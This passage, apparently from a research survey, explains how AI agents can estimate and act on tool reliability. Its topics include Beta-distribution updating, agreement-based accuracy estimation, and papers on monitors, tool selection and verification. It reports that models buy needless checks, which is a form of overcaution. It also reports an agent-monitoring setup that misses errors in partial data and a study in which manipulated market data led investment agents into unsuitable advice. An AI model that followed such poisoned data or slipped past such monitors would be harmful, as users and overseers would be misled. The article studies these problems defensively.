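Training and the stored examples both contributed substantially. But recovery took more steps, with Gemma averaging about 3.2 per task, up from 2.1. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, so the scores may favor agents that recover the way GPT-5 would.

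PALADIN's success may not carry over to silent errors, because it has to detect a failure before it can look up a remedy. A timeout produces a recognisable message that PALADIN can match against its examples, but a wrong total of $816 looks the same as a correct one. Some of PALADIN's training failures are inconsistent outputs rather than error messages, but the main results don't include a separate score for plausible wrong values.

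Varlamov and colleagues' results suggest that responding to an error message and resisting a wrong result are different skills. Before any training, Gemma 2 9B abstained after 99.5 percent of error messages but kept its correct answer against a wrong result only 9.2 percent of the time.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor their four agents. Once an error had appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed every step and could send the agent a correction. Before an answer became final, ordinary code checked whether its values appeared in the tool results and recalculated simple totals. The monitor then checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

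An early version only asked the monitor whether the answer was made up. Of the monitor's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking to code because a model judges answers poorly when it can't verify them.

| Outcome in runs with a fault | No monitor | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% |
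| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% |

The gains were largest for the weakest agents. Llama 3.1 8B went from 19 to 39 percent correct and Llama 3.1 70B from 33 to 55 percent. Some of this improvement may come from a better model's advice rather than from the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of wrong answers stated as fact fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents took about 11 steps.

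With partial data, the monitor lowered the rate of wrong answers stated as fact only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. Its step-by-step review began only after an error, and partial data usually doesn't produce one. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The code's checks also missed totals that matched the incomplete rows.

These results cover only runs with a planned fault, so they don't measure how often the monitor would spoil a correct answer when every tool works. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost some correct answers, which suggests that such losses could matter for strong agents.

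### Detecting bad data without giving better advice

An agent can also recognise bad data and still give bad advice. In *AgentDrift* (which also appeared as *Sell Me This Stock*), Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as investment advisers. They replayed 23-turn conversations with each model, once with clean market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents made recommendations that conflicted with the user's stated risk tolerance in 65 to 99 percent of turns. A standard quality score hardly changed, because it measured only whether a stock was relevant, not whether it was too risky for the user.

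According to Tao and Yin, Wu and colleagues found that agents didn't necessarily make better recommendations when they checked their own work or detected the contamination. One possible reason is that an agent can detect that a risk rating is wrong but have no way to find the right one, because every source it can reach carries the same bad rating. The manipulation was deliberate, but an accidental fault in a data feed could cause the same problem. The agent would then have to find an independent source or tell the user that it can't make a sound recommendation.

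## How should an agent represent its trust in each tool?

Suppose the café's agent works out the invoice itself and gets $876, and the calculator then returns $816. The agent can report either number, consult a third source, or tell the owner that the two differ. The best choice depends on how often the agent and the calculator each get such sums right.

### When the agent and the tool disagree

Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability p = 0.85, and let r be the tool's reliability. Assume for now that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match. The agent and the tool then disagree whenever at least one of them is wrong.

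| Case | Formula | r = 0.99 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tool is right | r(1 − p) | 14.85% | 12% |
| Only the agent is right | p(1 − r) | 0.85% | 17% |
| Both are wrong | (1 − p)(1 − r) | 0.15% | 3% |
| All disagreements | 1 − pr | 15.85% | 32% |

When the agent and the better tool disagree, the tool is right 94 percent of the time (14.85/15.85). When the agent disagrees with the worse tool, the tool is right only 38 percent of the time (12/32), and the agent's own answer is right 53 percent of the time.

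The tool's answer is the better bet when

r(1 − p) > p(1 − r)

Both sides contain −pr, which cancels and leaves r > p. So the agent should prefer the tool exactly when the tool is more reliable than the agent. This holds even if their errors aren't independent, because the probability that only the tool is right is r minus the probability that both are right, and the probability that only the agent is right is p minus that same probability.

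A tool that is less accurate than the agent itself can hurt the agent's performance. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive tool feedback with matched agents that receive none, and finds that persistently misleading feedback can leave agents worse off than no feedback.

Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Under the assumptions so far, two matching answers must both be right. But suppose the agent and the tool make the same mistake on 10 percent of problems, such as misreading "a quarter of the boxes", while their overall accuracies stay at 85 and 80 percent and their other errors remain independent. They then agree on 85.6 percent of problems, and the shared answer is right 88 percent of the time, so agreement raises the agent's chance of being right by only 3 percentage points.

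### Why one number per tool is too coarse

The rule needs values of r and p for the question at hand, and both vary. Suppose that 80 percent of an agent's questions concern stable facts and 20 percent concern current prices, with these made-up accuracies:

| | Stable facts | Current prices | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Agent's own answer | 98% | 30% | 84% |

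An agent that kept only the overall figures would always follow the search engine and be right 87 percent of the time. An agent that kept separate figures for each type of question would answer the stable questions itself, search for the prices, and be right 93 percent of the time. The overall figures also depend on the mix of questions as well as on the search engine, so a café that asked mostly about prices would find the same search engine much less reliable.

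A tool's reliability also depends on its version and on the size of the numbers, as the rounding errors in large subtractions and Mathematica's determinant bug show.

Research on human operators reached a similar view before language models used tools. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People tend to misuse a machine they trust too much and leave a useful one idle if they trust it too little. Lee and See also say that trust should have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It should also be specific to the part of the system in use and to the moment, since capability can change. An agent with one fixed trust score for "search" could match the tool's average reliability perfectly and still lack both resolution and specificity.

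There is a limit to how finely an agent should divide its records, because each division leaves fewer cases to learn from.

### Learning from checked results

An agent can estimate a tool's reliability by counting how often the tool has been right, but the raw percentage is misleading when there are few cases. A tool that has been right two times out of two scores 100%, but it may still make mistakes.

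A Beta distribution handles this by representing uncertainty about the reliability itself. It has two parameters, α and β, which behave like counts of right and wrong results, and its average is α/(α + β). *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the textbook rule for updating it. If C of N checked results are right, then

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + C, β + N − C)

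The starting values represent what the agent assumes before any checks. With Beta(1, 1), every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while starting from Beta(9, 1) is like having already seen nine right results and one wrong one.

| Starting point | Before any checks | After 17 of 20 right | After 180 of 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 87% | 90% |

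After 20 checks, the two starting points still lead to opposite decisions for an agent that is right 85 percent of the time, but after 200 the starting point hardly matters. The distribution's standard deviation measures how uncertain the estimate is. Starting from Beta(1, 1), it is 8 percentage points after the 20 checks and 2 points after the 200. High reliability takes many checks to establish. From the same start, a tool needs 98 right results and no wrong ones for its estimated reliability to reach 99 percent.

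The rule assumes that the results are independent, but the same paper notes that this is untrue of tasks linked by memory or tool use. Ten lookups in one outdated price list would count as ten failures, although all ten come from one fault.

Old evidence can also mislead when a tool changes. One remedy is to multiply the counts of past results by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95, before adding each new result. Suppose a calculator has been right 100 times and an update then makes it wrong every time. Starting from Beta(1, 1), an agent that counts all results equally needs 17 wrong results before its estimate of the calculator's accuracy drops below 85 percent. With discounting, it needs three. However, the discounted estimate can never rise above about 95 percent, even if the calculator is always right, because the discounted counts never total more than 20. Where a tool reports its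 version number, the agent could instead keep a full record for each version and start a new one, with a more cautious estimate, after each update.

Checking only some kinds of results can distort the estimate much more. Suppose a tool returns 900 right and 100 wrong results, and 100 of these results look suspicious, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right. An agent that checks only the suspicious results finds that 40 percent are right, far below the true 90 percent. If it counts everything it didn't check as right, its estimate is 94 percent, which is too high because it misses the 40 wrong results that looked fine.

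The agent can avoid both mistakes by also checking a random tenth of the other 900 results. On average, this sample contains 86 right results and 4 wrong ones. Each sampled result stands for ten, so the estimate is (40 + 860)/1,000, or 90 percent. Most of the random checks find no error, but without them the agent can't tell how many errors look normal.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

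Often nobody knows the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this situation in 1979. They had in mind doctors who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree, but it also works for tools that answer the same questions.

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without an answer key, but the pattern of agreement contains enough information if errors are independent. Consider yes-or-no questions on which each tool is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. Two tools agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

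a = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)

Suppose tools A and B agree on 81.5 percent of questions, A and C on 72.5 percent, and B and C on 67.5 percent. If a is the agreement rate for a pair, the three values of 2a − 1 are 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2r_A − 1)² = 0.81, where r_A is A's accuracy, so A is right 95 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 85 percent for B and 75 percent for C. The agreement rates would be identical if the tools were right only 5, 15 and 25 percent of the time, so the method also has to assume that they are better than chance.

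Dawid and Skene's procedure handles more tools and more possible answers by repeated estimation:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each tool's error rates as though those guesses were right.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to tools with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The full version keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can describe a tool that often misses a true "yes" but rarely returns a false one. The weights can overturn a majority. If A returns yes while B and C return no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of yes is 53 percent.

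The method gives badly wrong estimates when tools copy from the same source. Suppose B and C read the same price list, so they always agree, and each is right 75 percent of the time. A is still right 95 percent of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100 percent for B and C and only 72.5 percent for A. The agent could detect the mistake by mixing in a few questions with known answers.

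### A reliability table for image tools

In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of reliability scores for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. They first examined 1,229 runs by existing agents on three benchmarks. In 23 to 41 percent of the tasks where an agent used a tool's findings, a finding was wrong even though the tool had reported no error. The error reached the final answer in at least 82 percent of these cases. Nobody had planted these errors, so agents also accept mistakes that arise naturally.

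To build the table, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 1,200 practice tasks, which produced 10,795 tool calls. They sorted the calls by 21 types of task and by the tool's settings, and gave each combination the score

(valid calls + 1) / (all calls + 2)

This is the average of a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1). A call counted as valid if it ran normally, had the right format and belonged to a task that the agent answered correctly.

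| What the tool does | Type of task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| finds objects | counting objects | 0.926 |
| finds objects | deciding whether an object is present | 0.800 |
| counts detected objects | counting objects | 0.975 |
| measures an area | estimating a physical property | 0.706 |
| compares two images | detecting change | 0.321 |

When an agent calls a tool, the system looks up the tool's score for the exact settings used. If those settings have fewer than eight past calls, the system uses the score for a broader category, and if that category also has too few calls, it gives no score. Ordinary code first rejects results with missing fields or impossible values. A second copy of the agent's model then examines the image, the tool's intermediate results and the score, without seeing the agent's earlier reasoning. This copy is told to check more carefully when the score is low, but a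 high score alone isn't enough for it to accept a result. It can accept the result, ask for more evidence or reject it, and the agent receives only accepted results as evidence.

The table below shows accuracy with GPT-5 as the agent.

| Version | ThinkGeo (436 tasks) | EarthBench (248 tasks) | TerraLogic (545 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 21.1% | 64.9% | 26.4% |
| Verification without scores | 22.5% | 66.9% | 29.7% |
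| Verification with scores | 23.6% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The scores helped on all three benchmarks, but by only about five, three and nine tasks. Most of the improvement came from examining the tool's intermediate results. The whole system used 19 percent more tokens on EarthBench than the version with no verification.

Wrong findings still determined the answer in 70 to 76 percent of the tasks that contained one, down from 93 to 97 percent. The verifier can only use the evidence it has. In one case it correctly confirmed an average temperature calculated from seven images, but the question covered June to September and the September images were missing.

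The scoring also counts every call in a failed task as invalid, even if the tool was right and the agent made the mistake later, so the score of 0.321 may reflect hard questions as well as a poor tool. The table stays fixed after the practice tasks, so a tool's score wouldn't change if the tool later got worse. Liu and colleagues also used the scores from GPT-4o's runs for every other model.

### Available is not the same as correct

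Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, describe a system that does keep learning. It chooses among 5,172 tools and tries to avoid those that have stopped working. For each request, it finds the ten tools whose descriptions fit best and ranks them by

0.75 × fit with the request + 0.15 × learned reliability + 0.10 × quality of the tool's listing

RATED computes the middle term with a bandit algorithm, which learns about a tool only by calling it, just as a gambler learns what a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") pays only by playing it. Each tool has its own model, which predicts success from the content of the request and adds a bonus when there is little evidence about the tool, so that neglected tools are more likely to be called. After each call, the system multiplies that tool's old evidence by 0.95 and adds the new outcome.

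Chen and Liao simulated an outage by disabling 30 percent of the tools that the test requests needed, leaving out the most popular ones.

| Method | Chose a disabled tool | Chose the right tool and it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM's tool finder | 86.2% | 10.5% |
| RATED without feedback | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| Exclude a tool after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| Try up to three tools | 19.1% | 82.9% |
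| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |

Better matching of requests to tools accounts for most of the drop from 86.2 to 2.9 percent. Learning from outcomes accounts for the part from 19.4 to 2.9 percent. Two very simple methods did about as well, at least in this test. The disabled tools never recovered, which suits a method that excludes a tool forever. RATED's discounting would matter more if tools recovered.

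RATED counts a call as a success if it returns without an error or a timeout. The system therefore learns to avoid those failures but not silent errors, where a tool returns a wrong answer as if nothing had failed. For example, a calculator that promptly returned 816 for every invoice would have a perfect record.

An agent should keep separate estimates of how often a tool responds and how often its responses are right. Suppose one search service responds 99 percent of the time and is right in 80 percent of its responses, while another responds 90 percent of the time and is right in 99 percent of them. An agent that tracks only errors and timeouts would rate the first service higher. But the first service returns a wrong answer with no error message in about 20 percent of calls, compared with less than 1 percent for the second. When the second service fails to respond, the agent can tell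 that it needs to try something else.

### Accept, check, switch or report doubt

An estimate of reliability is useful only if it changes what the agent does. A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of the check

The chance of error is the chance that the agent's answer would be wrong without a check. Suppose a wrong payment costs the café a $25 late fee. The agent can ask the owner to look at the order, which takes $3 worth of the owner's time and catches 90 percent of errors.

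| Situation | Answer the agent would give | Chance it is wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with r = 0.99, no own answer | the calculator's | 1% | $0.23 |
| The same calculator disagrees with the agent | the calculator's | 6% | $1.42 |
| Calculator with r = 0.80 disagrees with the agent | the agent's own | 47% | $10.55 |

Only the last case justifies interrupting the owner. A remainder check that costs a fraction of a cent is worthwhile in all three, provided it can catch the likely error. Rerunning a program that always makes the same mistake has no value because it cannot catch the error. The formula also assumes that the agent can correct any error it catches and that the check never raises a false alarm.

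If no practical check can catch the likely fault, the agent should look for a tool that doesn't share it. If no such tool exists and an error would matter, the agent should give both totals and explain why they differ. When the agent disagrees with the calculator that is right 80 percent of the time, neither total is much more than 50 percent likely to be right, so giving only "$876" would overstate the agent's certainty. The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to when such a warning is needed, since Xuan and colleagues found that search made a model more confident in its wrong answers.

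Models often buy checks that cost more than they save. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. Each scenario stated the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash tested in 26. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests had no value because no result could have changed the best next decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios. These errors are avoidable, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages of 314 scenarios.

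An agent can also learn about a tool from an ordinary call, if it can tell which tool's result was right. In a route-planning scenario, relying on one adviser cost slightly more at first than reserving the routes of two (1.860 compared with 1.837), but it revealed whether that adviser was reliable and lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Reserving both routes revealed only whether at least one had worked. In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol always took the more informative option, Claude Sonnet 5 took it once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

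### Should the agent call a tool at all?

In the ICML 2026 position paper *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, Wang, Qian and colleagues argue that an agent should use an external tool if and only if its own reasoning cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty. By this standard, the café's agent should look up today's coffee price but do an easy multiplication itself.

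Unnecessary tool calls waste time and computation. They also keep a model from improving, because a model that hands over problems it could solve gets no practice at solving them. Training that rewards only correct answers makes this worse, since an answer copied from a tool gets the same reward as one the model worked out.

The argument about practice applies mainly to training, since a model whose parameters stay fixed in use doesn't lose any ability when it calls a calculator. For a single invoice, a call is worth making if the improvement in the answer outweighs the resources the call uses. If the model is right 85 percent of the time and a calculator that uses almost no resources is right 99 percent of the time, the model should call it even though it could often manage alone. Wang, Qian and colleagues' framework is more flexible than their title suggests. It weighs the resources used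 by reasoning against those used by calls, and it allows an agent to delegate a problem it could solve if delegating uses fewer. In such cases, they object to delegating by default.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to know what it can solve. The paper's project page makes good estimates of a model's abilities a condition for part of its training plan, but such estimates are still rough. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested how well eight small models' uncertainty predicted whether their tool calls were correct. The best measure was usually the total improbability of the words in the call, with an average AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. That is clearly better than chance, but the measure would still misjudge many calls. The result is only indirect evidence, because judging whether a call is correct is a different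 task from judging whether a call is needed.

A record of past results can supply some of the missing self-knowledge. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, estimate from a model's hidden states how likely it is to answer a given question correctly by itself, and how likely each of six other models, its advisers, is to be right. They update these estimates whenever they learn the correct answer. The model uses the advice when its expected accuracy with advice is at least as high as its accuracy alone:

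Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ) ≥ κ

T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser's answer, and κ is the model's accuracy alone. The model's accuracy is ρ with good advice and κ − δ with bad advice. If κ = 0.85, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.30, the model should use the advice only when T is at least 0.75. For a weaker model with κ = 0.60 and the same ρ and δ, a T of 0.46 is enough. If the model always copied its adviser, ρ would be 1 and δ would equal κ, so the condition would reduce to T ≥ κ, which is essentially the earlier rule.

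On its own, Qwen3-14B answered 66.5 percent of the harder questions correctly. The table shows the results when Feng and colleagues replaced some or all of the advisers' answers with wrong ones.

| Share of advice replaced | Always uses advice | BaRe-Mem | How often BaRe-Mem uses advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The system improved noticeably after learning the outcomes of about 170 questions, fewer than 1 percent of the total. But it examines the advisers' answers before deciding whether to use them, so it prevents errors but doesn't reduce the number of calls. It also needs access to the model's internal states. The experiment involved other models, not calculators or solvers.

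### Telling the model or enforcing the estimate

A developer who has a reliability estimate for a tool can give it to the model or have the surrounding software act on it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) studied a case in which the model could have requested a warning. Agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, which learns from the citations between papers. One call returned the network's predicted subject and its confidence. A separate call returned a score meant to be high when the prediction was likely to be wrong.

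With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's answer matched the network's in 97.6 to 99.2 percent of cases. Varlamov and colleagues cite this as evidence that models adopt tool results even when they have access to diagnostics. Their claim is accurate, but in 83 percent of cases the agent made exactly one call and never looked at the warning score. The experiment therefore shows that agents don't seek out warnings, but gives much less evidence about what they do with a warning they have read.

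Copying the network also worked better than the obvious alternative. The table breaks down accuracy by how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network share its subject.

| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent alone | Neural network | Agent with a neighbour lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 13% |
| 30–70% | 20% | 44% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 81% |

The network beat the agent's unaided answer in every row, so by the rule r > p the agent was right to follow it. Two models from other families followed the network in only 53 and 60 percent of cases, and they scored 32 and 36 percent where the network scored 49. In the last row, looking up the neighbours' known subjects worked better than the network, but the agent with the network couldn't choose this method because it didn't have the lookup tool.

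Wang and Vemuri then let software choose between the two tools, using the lookup when the neighbours' known subjects mostly agreed. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent in the last row, but fell from 29 to 18 percent in the first row and from 44 to 41 percent in the second. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1 to 47.5 percent. The researchers estimate that even the best rule based on four common signals, including the network's confidence, would achieve at most a third of the accuracy gain possible with perfect choices. Letting software choose the tool does not correct a poor estimate of which tool to trust.

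Telling the model the estimate has only partly worked. Reliability labels made the models Yang and colleagues tested somewhat less likely to adopt wrong search results. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, but the models still sometimes failed to work out which action those probabilities favored. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

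This suggests giving the arithmetic to software and the explanation to the model. A program can keep the counts, compare r with p, choose the tool and use the formula to decide when to require a check. BaRe-Mem goes further and reduces the model's attention to less reliable advisers, so its effect doesn't depend on how the model interprets a score. RSure-Agent combines the two approaches by having a model weigh the score and software keep rejected results out of the agent's evidence.

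The model still needs the estimate for questions the records don't cover. It also needs a notice when software discards a tool's result, so that it can report this to the user.
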